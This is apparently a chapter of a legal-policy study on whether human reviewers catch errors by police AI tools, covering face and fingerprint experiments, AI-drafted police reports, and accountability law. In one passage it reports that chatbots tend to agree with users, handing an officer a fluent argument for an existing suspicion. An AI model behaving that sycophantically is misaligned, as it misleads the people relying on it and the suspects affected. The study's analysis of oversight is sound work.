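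## Does human review catch the machine's errors?

Most of the European and British rules just described rely on a human reviewer to notice when a machine's conclusion is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people do notice, at first with airline pilots. They found that automation bias can make people ignore even clear evidence that the machine is wrong. More recent experiments have used fingerprints, faces and legal documents.

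In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) explains that measuring review requires knowing both how often reviewers accept correct output and how often they catch wrong output. A detective who approves everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Laws that require review seldom require anyone to measure either rate.

### Fingerprints and faces

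Police fingerprint software compares a mark from a crime scene with stored prints and returns a ranked list of candidates, much as a face search does. The first test with this software was unusually realistic because the examiners did not know they were in an experiment. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, added 160 lists to the ordinary work of each of 23 qualified examiners, who made 55,200 comparisons in all. They put the true match at the top of some lists and lower down in others, and left it out of most.

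The examiners wrongly declared a match 49 times, and these errors clustered in the first and second places on the lists. Thirty-seven of them may have been misclicks, since the examiner had marked more than one match in the same list, but the other twelve also clustered near the top. In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled some of the lists and false matches still clustered there, which suggests that the clustering did not arise simply because the top candidates looked more like the mark.

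False matches were rare, about one in 1,100 comparisons, but Dror and Wertheim warn against treating this as an error rate. Their database held only about 3,000 sets of prints, and therefore few similar prints from different people, whereas a police system may search tens of millions. The examiners also missed 27% of the true matches they were shown.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment in which some people saw an explicit answer, rather than a ranking that only hints at one. The researchers asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or another human. In fact, the researchers had chosen the labels so that, for each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same person" and the rest saw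 "different people".

Volunteers without labels wrongly called the faces of different people a match 19% of the time. The rate was 25% with the label "same person" and 17% with the label "different people". The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers wanted to see before saying "same". They apparently did not distract anyone, since volunteers with labels told faces apart about as well as those without. Telling reviewers to pay attention will therefore probably not remove the bias.

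Labels from a supposed human had the same effect as labels from a supposed computer, which suggests that automation bias is partly the ordinary influence of someone else's opinion. The effect was fairly modest. Hiding the label would have prevented about six false matches per hundred, but not the nineteen that people made by themselves.

Humans and algorithms can do better together if neither sees the other's answer. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people, including 57 forensic face examiners, and four algorithms on 20 hard pairs of faces. The best algorithm scored above the median examiner. Averaging several examiners' ratings was substantially more accurate than relying on one examiner, and averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's was more accurate than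 using either alone. The Australian university UNSW (2018) reported that individual scores ranged from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to 100%. One of the study's researchers, who works at UNSW, found this variation worrying because courts commonly hear from only one examiner.

Averaging an examiner's rating with an algorithm's helps because the two make different mistakes. A hairstyle may mislead the examiner while poor lighting misleads the algorithm, and the errors partly cancel out. If the examiner has already read the algorithm's answer, her rating contains some of the algorithm's error, so less of that error cancels out.

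### Better machines, rarer errors

The labels in Howard's experiment were worthless, and a sensible reviewer who knew this would have ignored them. Later researchers used realistic systems. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. The participants judged whether the faces matched, saw the system's verdict, and answered again without another look at the faces. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

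Participants' average accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw the machine's answers. They could have scored 92.3% by copying the machine, so they must often have overruled it when it was right. On the six pairs where it was wrong, many people abandoned a correct answer after seeing its verdict. Accuracy on those pairs fell by 31% when people had ten seconds to look, and by about 45% when they had less. People who had said they were guessing switched to the machine's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had said they were definitely right.

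If only the number of mistakes matters, the human should have been left out of this task, in which untrained people had a few seconds and only two pictures to go on. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a detective who can also find out where the suspect was.

Accurate systems create another difficulty, because people are worse at noticing rare events. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, cite an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of the mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. If a reviewer's failures follow the same pattern, she will miss about 12 errors per hundred results from a tool that is wrong half the time, and about 5 from a tool that is wrong one time in ten. The more accurate tool is still safer, but the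 reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors.

In their own experiments, Mueller and colleagues used 160 pairs of faces, of which 16 were mismatched, and a system that got every pair right. They told participants that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier faces. No participant did as well as the system. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident about hard pairs, while people who saw the similarity score were not. A score such as Keller's 0.91 may therefore help a reviewer who understands it.

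*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) used a task closer to police work. Its 149 participants played face examiners and compared a robber's picture with three candidates, none of whom was the robber. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick him.

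In the other task, the random details were biographical. One man had convictions for similar crimes, another had been in prison when the robbery happened, and a third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 participants who picked someone, 51% picked the man with the convictions, and 26% picked the man in prison, who could not have done it. Most participants also failed a memory check, so some were probably careless. Still, if Osei sees Keller's old burglary conviction beside his photograph, it may well influence how she judges his face.

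In the same experiment, 74% of participants in the first task and 57% in the second chose an innocent man, although the right answer was "none of them". A candidate list can lead people to assume that the culprit must be on it.

Poor images probably make human reviewers even less likely to catch the machine's errors. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that people relied more on an algorithm's decision when masks hid part of the faces. Stills from shop cameras often show no more of a face than those images did.

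Professionals may resist wrong AI advice better than volunteers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public responded to wrong AI advice on an easy identification task. The predicted rate of following the advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so this doesn't show that training would halve errors, but it suggests that figures from online volunteers may exaggerate the problem in a well-run police unit. Many units are not well run, though. Stewart and Kukucka cite a report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

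### Analysts, court staff and language models

*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) used eye-tracking to study police analysts who work out whether one offender committed several crimes, and found that they frequently compared the software's suggestions with their traditional analysis of how the offender had behaved. This doesn't prove that they caught the software's errors, but they had their own method that could give a different answer, which someone comparing two blurred faces may not have.

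The most encouraging result with a language model comes from a civil court. If a person sued over a debt never responds, a court can order payment by default after someone checks the creditor's papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 such judgments from Los Angeles. The court should have refused 4% of them entirely and awarded less money in another 10%, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before judgment. The standard set by human review without AI is therefore not very high.

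The researchers then built an assistant that compares a case with a list of legal requirements and cites the documents behind each recommendation. On requirements that involve searching many documents, users made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time with the assistant than without it.

The task in this experiment was different from the one in the experiments with faces, so the results may not conflict as they seem to. An expert checking whether a creditor has filed a particular document can follow the citation and see at once whether the assistant is right, because the answer is in the file. The police file has no page that someone could check in the same way to find out whether the man in the yard is Keller.

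Citations can also mislead reviewers. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), which evaluates AI descriptions of police body-camera video, considers systems that link each claim to the exact part of the recording. The link makes a claim easy to check, but it can make a wrong claim look as if someone had already checked it. Software that tested whether the clip supported the claim had a false-positive rate of 4.0%. A prosecutor who sees a time stamp after every sentence may assume that an officer watched the clips.

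Language-model summaries can also leave out important facts, which checking citations will not reveal. Suppose software summarises forty witness interviews for Osei. The summary correctly reports that two neighbours saw a white van, but omits a third who saw two teenagers climb over the yard wall. Osei can check every sentence against the transcripts and find nothing wrong. As Williams points out, nothing in an output shows what is missing, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. A police force could have someone read a random sample of interviews in full and count how often the software left out something important. The fingerprint and face experiments provide little evidence about this kind of error, because the reviewers in them had everything they needed in front of them.

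### Can a review rule do harm?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that human review is worse than useless if it often fails. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, including Washington State's rule that serious decisions based on face recognition need "meaningful human review". Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require meaningful human input.

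Green argues that all of these oversight requirements give people a job that, according to most of the research, they cannot do reliably. He also argues that if a law allows any algorithm that a human oversees, adding a human overseer makes even a bad algorithm legally acceptable. Legislators then think they have dealt with the danger, so they don't ask whether the agency should use the tool at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

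He would therefore require an agency, before it adopts a tool, to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could use the tool only after the public had reviewed the explanation and approved it.

Green's first point is too strong if it means that reviewers are useless. The staff who check European passenger data discarded at least five in six of the software's hits, and Hua's participants did better with the machine than without it. But his second point holds even if reviewers sometimes succeed, because nobody knows how often they fail. The passenger-data figures show how many hits the staff discarded but not how many wrong ones they let through, which Green would presumably have wanted to know before the system started.

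Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, fears that some officers make no judgment at all. His main example is Angela Lipps, whom police arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025 after face recognition linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges on Christmas Eve.

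"Cognitive surrender" means accepting a machine's answer with little scrutiny and without thinking the matter through. The term comes from work by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School. Vagle, a law professor at Georgia State University, believes the design of AI tools encourages such surrender. The tools give one best answer in a confident tone without showing how they reached it, so the user has little to examine and no obvious reason to keep looking. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so an officer who already suspects someone may get a fluent argument for the suspicion and mistake it for a second opinion.

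The essay explains how surrender could happen better than it shows how often it does. A list of wrongful arrests leaves out every case in which an officer doubted the software and dropped the matter. Vagle also writes in one place that it is unclear how much police corroborated the match to Lipps, and in another that her arrest rested entirely on the software's error. Most of the experiments show that the machine influences people's judgment, not that people stop judging. But participants have to give an answer for every pair of faces, while a busy officer can forward a name without looking at the face, so surrender may be more common at work than in the laboratory.

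### Designs that catch more errors

The most direct response to automation bias is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has reached her own. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that face-search systems remove biographical details, hide the scores and shuffle the candidates. Alternatively, the examiner could record a judgment before seeing the scores, then document any change of mind. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023) describes how the Dutch national police have designed their fingerprint searches to limit bias, and proposes the system as a benchmark. Riemen manages that system, so an outside evaluation would be useful.

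Recording a judgment before seeing the machine's answer may not be enough. Many of Hua's participants did this and still gave up a correct answer once they saw the machine's, though the record at least shows when this happens. Howard and colleagues suggest a stronger arrangement, in which the examiner never sees the algorithm's result and another person combines it with the examiner's judgment. This is possible when software compares two given pictures. But when it has searched millions of faces, the examiner knows that the software chose every candidate, even if she doesn't know which one it ranked first.

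A second reviewer helps for the same reason averaging does, but only if she doesn't know the first one's opinion. In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer who had nothing to do with them. Dror and Wertheim note that the software could find such a similar print because it searched tens of millions. Other FBI examiners confirmed the match, knowing that a colleague had already made it. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail before the Spanish police identified someone else. Howard found that a human's verdict biased people as much as a computer's, which suggests why confirmations like these provide so little additional evidence.

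Supervisors can also plant errors to see whether reviewers notice. Airports do this with X-ray machines that insert pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who cannot be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If Osei picks one of these lookalikes, she and her supervisor learn something about her judgment without anyone being arrested.

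Axon sells Draft One, a program that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. Departments can have it insert nonsense that the officer must find and remove, but the ACLU calls Axon's safeguards dubious and reports that departments often don't use them. Even when they do, this test shows only whether the officer read the report, so it can give false comfort about the report's accuracy. An officer could delete a sentence about a flying elephant and still miss that the software wrote "I hit him" where the suspect had said "I hid him".

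Planted errors also make it possible to interpret the *override rate*, the share of the machine's results that reviewers reject. Suppose an analyst rejects 5% of face matches. She may be excellent and have a tool that is right 96% of the time, or she may be missing most of its errors. To find out, her force secretly adds known cases to her work. She rejects 40% of the false matches and 1% of the true ones. If *x* is the share of real matches that are wrong, then

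**0.40*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.05**

and *x* is about 10%. The tool is wrong one time in ten, and she lets six in ten of its errors through. The calculation assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so a force should take them from its own past mistakes where it can.

### 1,700 hours of checking

All of these designs take time. In the earlier example, the software that flags suspicious journeys produces about 10,100 alerts in one scan of a state's vehicles. Reviewing them at ten minutes each takes about 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year. Ten minutes is enough to look at a car's recent journeys and the owner's record, but hardly enough to find out why someone drove to Carrizo Springs. If the force scans every month, it needs about twelve full-time reviewers.

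Investigators already have too much to read. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025), Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues interviewed twelve investigators at a British agency. One called the incoming data "enormous", and another complained that existing tools produced many false positives. The investigators wanted software that would reduce manual work, but they also wanted people to validate its output. Validation takes time, so a police chief should not count all the time the software saves as a gain.

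The table shows what could happen to the 10,100 alerts, which include 99 traffickers. As before, a careful analyst rejects 90% of the innocent drivers and 10% of the traffickers. A hurried analyst is assumed to reject only half of the innocent drivers. The second reviewer is optimistically assumed to be as good as the first and to make unrelated mistakes.

| How the force reviews the alerts | Hours | Innocent drivers passed to police | Traffickers passed to police |
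|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes on each alert | 1,700 | 1,000 | 89 |
| Ten minutes on each, then a blind second review of those that pass | 1,900 | 100 | 80 |
| One minute on each alert | 170 | 5,000 | 89 |
| Ten minutes on a random tenth, no action on the rest | 170 | 100 | 9 |

A second review adds only about a tenth to the work here, because it covers only the alerts left after the first. It clears nine in ten of the remaining innocent drivers but misses nine more traffickers.

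If the force lacks time to review every alert carefully, it can rush the reviews or leave some alerts unreviewed. Rushing is more tempting because the force misses fewer traffickers and can still say that a person reviewed every alert. But it also sends fifty times as many innocent drivers to the police as careful review of a tenth of the alerts would. A law that requires only "human review" accepts a one-minute review as readily as a ten-minute one.

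It is uncertain how much less accurate reviewers are when they hurry. Dror and Wertheim found that quicker fingerprint comparisons were more often wrong, especially when the true match was not at the top of the list, but this was a correlation, so haste may not have caused the errors. Hua's participants were less accurate when they had less time to look, but time pressure did not significantly increase how often the system's errors misled them. The experiment included only two such errors at each speed, so it could easily have missed an effect.

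### When review is more than a signature

To check the machine's conclusion, the reviewer needs, above all, information or a method that the machine did not supply. The court reviewers had the creditor's documents, and the crime analysts had their own method of comparing offences. An analyst who reviews flagged drivers needs to see the journeys themselves and have some way to learn of any innocent reason for them.

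The analyst should also form her own view before she sees the machine's result, as far as the task allows, and have enough time to do so. Rejecting a result must not be harder for her than accepting it. If accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a written explanation to an inspector, a tired analyst will accept more than she should. The police force could ask for a short reason either way.

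Somebody also has to test the reviewer with planted errors, because her confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy. Mueller's participants had only weak insight into how well they were doing. A force that has never run such a test doesn't know how many errors its reviewers catch, even if they review every result.

Even review that meets all these conditions can be only moderately accurate for face matches, since Howard's volunteers mistook one person for another about one time in five with no label to mislead them. Osei could study the picture from the yard for an hour and still be wrong about Keller, so she would also need corroborating evidence.

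## Who answers when the machine is wrong?

Some of a machine's errors will get past any reviewer, and the law then has to decide who answers for them. That could be the company that made the tool, the police force that bought it, the officer who used it, the prosecutor who relied on the result, or the judge who approved an arrest because of it. Each can usually blame someone else. The officer can say that her force approved the tool, the force can say that it believed the maker's figures, and the maker can say that it told officers to check everything.

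AI-drafted police reports are a good example because one wrong sentence can pass all five of them. Prosecutors and judges rely on the report, and the officer will probably reread it before she testifies, perhaps a year later, when she remembers little else about the incident.

### How software writes a police report

Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, launched Draft One in April 2024. It runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI platform, according to Popular Science's *Utah bill would require cops to disclose AI-authored police reports*, so it uses the same kind of model as ChatGPT. Speech recognition transcribes the camera's audio, and the model uses the transcript and Axon's instructions to write a narrative in the style of a police report. It leaves marked gaps for details that the recording lacks. The officer fills these in, edits the text, confirms that she has checked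 it and files it under her name.

Axon designed Draft One not to save the model's original draft. One of its product managers explained at an industry discussion that storing it would create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. The digital rights group EFF argues that without the original, it is hard to tell whether an officer is lying about which parts of the report she wrote.

An officer who signs a report drafted by AI may not know whether a sentence came from her own memory or from the software. Suppose the report contains the sentence "Keller reached into his waistband", and the video is too dark to show it. The officer may have remembered the movement and typed the sentence herself. Or the software may have written it because someone on the recording shouted "watch his waistband", and she found it plausible and signed. After rereading the report a few times, she may sincerely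 remember the movement. If the first draft still exists, a defence lawyer can quickly check whether the software supplied the sentence. But the draft cannot show whether the officer would have remembered the movement without reading it. To show that, she would have had to record her own account before she read the draft.

Supervisors are unlikely to notice such a sentence. The criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues gave 92 experienced supervisors 80 reports, 20 of which officers had drafted with Draft One. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), the supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as clearly less accurate, but identified them no better than chance. The supervisors rated accuracy rather than counting mistakes, so wordy prose may partly explain the lower ratings. Still, a police chief should not expect a sergeant to recognise machine text that an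 officer has not disclosed.

### A frog, a drink-driving case and a detective

The best-known mistake of this sort harmed nobody. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing Draft One and a competitor when an AI-written report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel told a local television station that the software had picked up *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. A person caught the error before anyone submitted the report, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). Human review worked, but no reader could have missed this error. If the film had been a crime drama, the software might have attributed a line to the suspect that sounded like a confession.

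A more worrying example comes from Chicago, where immigration agents used AI to write reports on their own use of force. Associated Press' *Judge warns of AI-written immigration use-of-force reports* (2025) reports that Judge Sara Ellis criticised this in a footnote. She described an agent who gave ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it for a narrative. Body-camera footage contradicted some of the agents' reports, and she thought their use of AI might explain why. But an agent who wants to justify violence can also write an inaccurate report without AI, and a court can't easily tell which happened without the original prompts and drafts.

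AI affected the outcome of an Arizona hearing although nobody had identified an error. A state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera on 29 October 2026 for driving under the influence. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the arrest report alleged that he had driven at 100 miles an hour, smelled of alcohol and shown six of six signs of intoxication in sobriety tests. It ended with a note that it "was generated with assistance from Truleo AI" and reflected the officer's own observations.

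Daniel Fenzel ruled that he could not determine probable cause because he could not tell whether AI had written all or part of the allegations. He released Quidera but did not dismiss the case. Quidera then missed his court date in November. ABC News calls Fenzel a judge, but Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, identifies him as a court commissioner.

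Fenzel's reason is understandable but too broad. Officers have long dictated reports to typists and copied stock phrases, and if a trooper smelled alcohol, it hardly matters who composed the sentence. Fenzel needed to know whether the trooper would have reported the smell without the software, but he apparently had no notes or first draft to check. He could perhaps have asked the trooper to confirm the main facts in person. The ruling may also discourage other departments from disclosing their use of such software when disclosure is optional, because the police lost this hearing after being candid.

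The British case involves alleged deliberate misuse. In June, Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that a Derbyshire detective was under criminal investigation for perverting the course of justice after allegedly using AI to create evidential material in several cases. According to Irish Legal News' *England*, the documents included victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) reported that by August the authorities were reviewing several rape convictions, but nobody had brought charges.

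The police watchdog has opened a separate inquiry into alleged gross misconduct. TechSpot reports that the force approved Microsoft's Copilot in May 2025 for drafting and summarising, provided officers did not enter operational or personal data. The detective allegedly entered such data and used Copilot to assess risks and justify decisions. The watchdog has made no finding. Alex Murray, who heads the national PoliceAI centre, has told several forces to stop drafting court statements with AI.

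### What California and Utah require

California has the most detailed law on AI-written police reports, in force since January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025) reproduces its text. A report written even partly with AI must name every program used and prominently state that it "was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that she has reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must now keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it used.

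The law sets no penalty for an agency that breaks these rules, and no procedure for a judge to follow if the draft is missing. The agency need not record which version of the software it used or what instructions the software received. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, which makes it harder for a defence lawyer to present the draft as an earlier version of the officer's story. The lawyer can still ask the officer why he changed the draft or left it unchanged.

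Its definition of AI is narrow too, covering software that drafts a report from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. If an officer types three lines into a general chatbot, a lawyer could argue that the law does not apply. The law also binds only state and local agencies, so it would not have covered the immigration agents in Chicago even if they had worked in Los Angeles.

Utah requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a police report to disclose AI-generated content and its author to certify that he has read it for accuracy. Each agency must also have a policy that warns staff of possible discipline. The law does not require anyone to keep the draft. It was already in force at the time of the frog incident in Heber City.

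Another bill, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), proposed in January that agencies publish which safeguards they switch on, such as a minimum amount of human editing, planted errors and limits on the types of crime. This is a good idea because a maker can advertise a safeguard that its customers have disabled, and a defence lawyer would otherwise have trouble finding out.

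Few other states have acted. In June 2026 Stateline named only California and Utah as having recent laws on AI-written police reports, though it said there might be others. Police in three Wyoming cities are testing AI for reports and evidence, and SmarterArticles notes that the state requires neither disclosure nor retention of drafts.

### What each person can know, and what can happen to them

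A signature works best as a safeguard when the signer can find errors. The table shows who has the knowledge and who faces sanctions in the United States.

| Who | What they can know | What they usually can't know | What can happen to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Test results, faults that other customers report, changes between versions | What happened in the particular case | Loss of the contract, claims by the buyer, occasionally a lawsuit by the person harmed |
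| Police force | Settings, training, how often officers correct the software | How the model works inside | Damages if its own policy or custom caused a violation of rights |
| Officer | What she saw and heard | How often the tool errs elsewhere | Discipline, damages, prosecution if she knowingly lied |
| Prosecutor | What the file contains and what police answer when asked | AI use that police conceal | Loss of the evidence or the conviction, professional discipline; almost never damages |
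| Judge | What the application or the parties disclose | Almost everything else | Reversal on appeal; no damages |

The officer is the easiest to punish but sees too few cases to notice a pattern. Suppose a force of 500 officers files 50,000 AI-drafted reports a year, and one draft in 200 contains a serious error. If officers catch 60% of these errors, they correct 150 reports and file 100 with the error still in them. The average officer catches a serious error about once every three years and probably assumes it was a fluke. A force that compared first drafts with final reports would see all 150 corrections and might notice that the software keeps confusing two speakers.

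Excluding evidence helps a defendant most, but American courts rarely exclude it over an honest mistake. In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), police arrested a man because a computer still listed a warrant that a court had cancelled, and they found marijuana. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use it because court staff had made the error. *Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this to isolated carelessness in police record-keeping. The rule on false statements in warrant applications, which troubled the prosecution in *Tolbert*, likewise covers only deliberate or reckless falsehoods.

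Drafting software therefore creates a gap in accountability. An officer who carelessly signs a false sentence written by the software has not lied deliberately, so the warrant may remain valid and a perjury prosecution would probably fail. Courts have some room to close this gap. In *Evans*, Justice O'Connor wrote that police could not reasonably rely on a record system that had no means of ensuring its accuracy and routinely led to false arrests. The same reasoning could apply to a police force that never tested its drafting tool and threw away the drafts that would have exposed the tool's errors.

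Damages are uncertain as well. The detective in *Osorio v. Kilmer* failed to get the suit dismissed on grounds of immunity, but to recover from an American city, a victim must trace the violation to a city policy or custom under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978). Some cities settle, as Detroit did when it paid Robert Williams $300,000 over his wrongful arrest. English law is more favorable to claimants because a chief constable is liable for the unlawful acts of officers on duty, and an officer's good faith does not by itself excuse an unlawful arrest.

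Prosecutors are immune from damages for their decisions to charge, but they can stop a bad report more easily than anyone else. In 2024 the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept narratives written with AI. It mentioned a report that had placed an officer at a scene where he had not been. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), prosecutors must also find out what police know that favours the accused, which is difficult if the file conceals the use of software. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* gives the example of a report that mentions only a review of surveillance footage and "subsequent investigation", although an algorithm made the identification.

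The person harmed usually has no contract with the maker, so contract terms help only if the police force negotiates good ones. A force could require the maker to report known faults, keep old versions, let defence experts test them, and pay if a hidden fault leads to a wrongful arrest. Some American forces instead signed secrecy agreements with the FBI to get devices that track mobile phones, and prosecutors dropped some cases to avoid disclosing how the devices worked.

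New European rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly cover software. People can claim compensation under them for injury, including recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data. The rules do not list loss of liberty, so a man jailed for a week because of a faulty match may have no claim under them against the software's maker unless the experience made him ill.

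Punishing an officer also does little for people already convicted. The University of York (2026) reports that at least 64 serving or former British police officers went to prison between 2023 and 2026, and that the authorities have no legal duty to review earlier convictions in which such officers played a key part. Prosecutors are reviewing the Derbyshire cases anyway, but a careless officer who relied on a bad tool for years might never prompt such a review. Dorset Police, another English force, found no disciplinary proceedings over AI misuse between January 2023 and May 2026. This could mean that its staff behaved well or that nobody checked for misuse.

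### Trade secrets and State v. Pickett

If a defendant blames the tool, its maker may refuse to reveal how it works. Makers of forensic software treat their source code, the instructions that programmers wrote, as a trade secret, which is commercially valuable information that a company takes care to keep from competitors. They argue that the code would lose its value if rivals saw it, and that defence experts can judge a program by its test results.

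A New Jersey appeals court rejected this argument in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors accused Corey Pickett of a fatal shooting in Jersey City and relied on TrueAllele, the program from the Wakefield case, to link his DNA to a gun and a ski mask. His lawyers wanted to examine the source code before the judge decided whether the results were reliable enough for a jury. Cybergenetics offered to let an expert read it on terms that allowed only handwritten notes and imposed a liability of $1 million if secrets leaked. The company estimated that reading the code's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

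The court ordered the prosecution to provide the code and related documents under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A defendant has to show a particular need for the code. The judge considers how specific the request is, whether expert evidence supports it, and how to protect the company's property. The appeal judges thought that independent scrutiny of the code was necessary to decide properly whether the program carried out the underlying science.

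They had good reason, because a defence expert who gained access to New York City's own DNA program had found an undisclosed function that discarded some data. Test results are better than code for learning how often a program is wrong, but a test on 200 samples can easily miss a fault that affects one sample in 5,000. A protective order also deals with most of the commercial worry, since the defendant's expert is not a competitor. Civil courts routinely use such orders when companies sue each other over software.

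*Pickett* binds only courts in New Jersey, and New York's highest court upheld Wakefield's conviction a year later although his lawyers never saw the code. Seeing the code would also help less with language models, because their behaviour depends mainly on billions of numbers set in training. Reading those numbers would not tell an expert why the software wrote "into his waistband". Axon does not own OpenAI's model, so it could not hand that over either. For an AI-drafted report, the defence needs the audio, the transcript, the maker's instructions to the model and the first draft. Only the instructions are plausibly a trade secret, so a police force that keeps the other three can disclose them without exposing the maker's technology.

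### Is the responsible officer a scapegoat?

A lawyer for Arizona's police department told ABC News that the trooper remains the author and must check the draft against body-camera footage and correct any errors. A supervisor must then review it. Making the trooper responsible gives the court someone to question, but it places most of the blame on the person with the least influence over the tool.

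The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the role of the person nearest a failed machine, who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and its makers, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some of the blame because she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had designed her job, which was to watch a machine that did nearly everything right, and people are known to be bad at such jobs.

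The opposing worry is that nobody will check the software if nobody has to answer for it. The computer scientist Simon Thorne argues in Police Professional that checking is meant both to correct the text and to keep responsibility with someone who can explain where the evidence came from and why it deserves trust. An experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) gives some support for holding people responsible. Volunteers worked on a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, and those who expected to have to justify their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias. But police officers have much more to lose than laboratory volunteers, and fear of punishment might lead an officer to hide a mistake.

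Both sides can be right, because accountability makes people more careful only about things they can check. A trooper can fairly answer for the claim that he smelled alcohol, since nobody knows better than he does, but not for the error rate of Truleo's software. Whether he can answer for a misheard word depends on whether his shift leaves him time to check the draft. Checking it against forty minutes of footage takes about forty minutes, which may be longer than writing the report would have taken. If his department buys the tool to save time, gives him five minutes to check the draft and then disciplines him for missing an error, he is a scapegoat, even though the written policy looks strict.

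The force therefore also needs a named official who answers for choosing the tool, testing it and giving officers enough time. Senior officers do sometimes face consequences for such failures. In January 2026 Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, retired early after his force had helped to justify a ban on visiting football fans by citing crowd trouble at a match that Copilot had invented. Guildford had told Parliament that the error came from an ordinary web search, and corrected himself only when he learned that someone had used Copilot.

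## What should a code of criminal procedure say?

Most existing rules on police AI are in data protection acts, product regulations and police policies. Many of them would do more good in a code of criminal procedure. Officers, prosecutors and judges work from the code when they arrest, charge and try people, and it can also settle what happens to a case when police break a rule.

### One chapter or twenty amendments

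In 2025, legal scholars worked out two ways to bring AI into Kazakhstan's Criminal Procedure Code. Parliament could amend about twenty articles. Investigators could then use AI to analyse evidence and draft decisions, and courts could order a repeat examination if an expert had relied on AI. Courts could also use speech recognition to produce hearing records, subject to the judge's approval of the text. Alternatively, parliament could add a separate chapter listing the permitted tools, their limits, who oversees them and how to appeal. Either way, the official who makes a decision would stay legally responsible for it.

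If AI rules are added to the code's existing articles, an investigator who looks up how to examine a phone finds the relevant AI rule there too. But drafters can easily set different standards for similar work. The Kazakh proposals require a prosecutor's algorithms to be transparent and reproducible, while the clause for investigators only bars AI from deciding without them. Investigators draw more conclusions about suspects, and earlier, so they need the stricter rule at least as much as prosecutors do. Putting the AI rules in a single chapter makes such a mismatch easier to spot.

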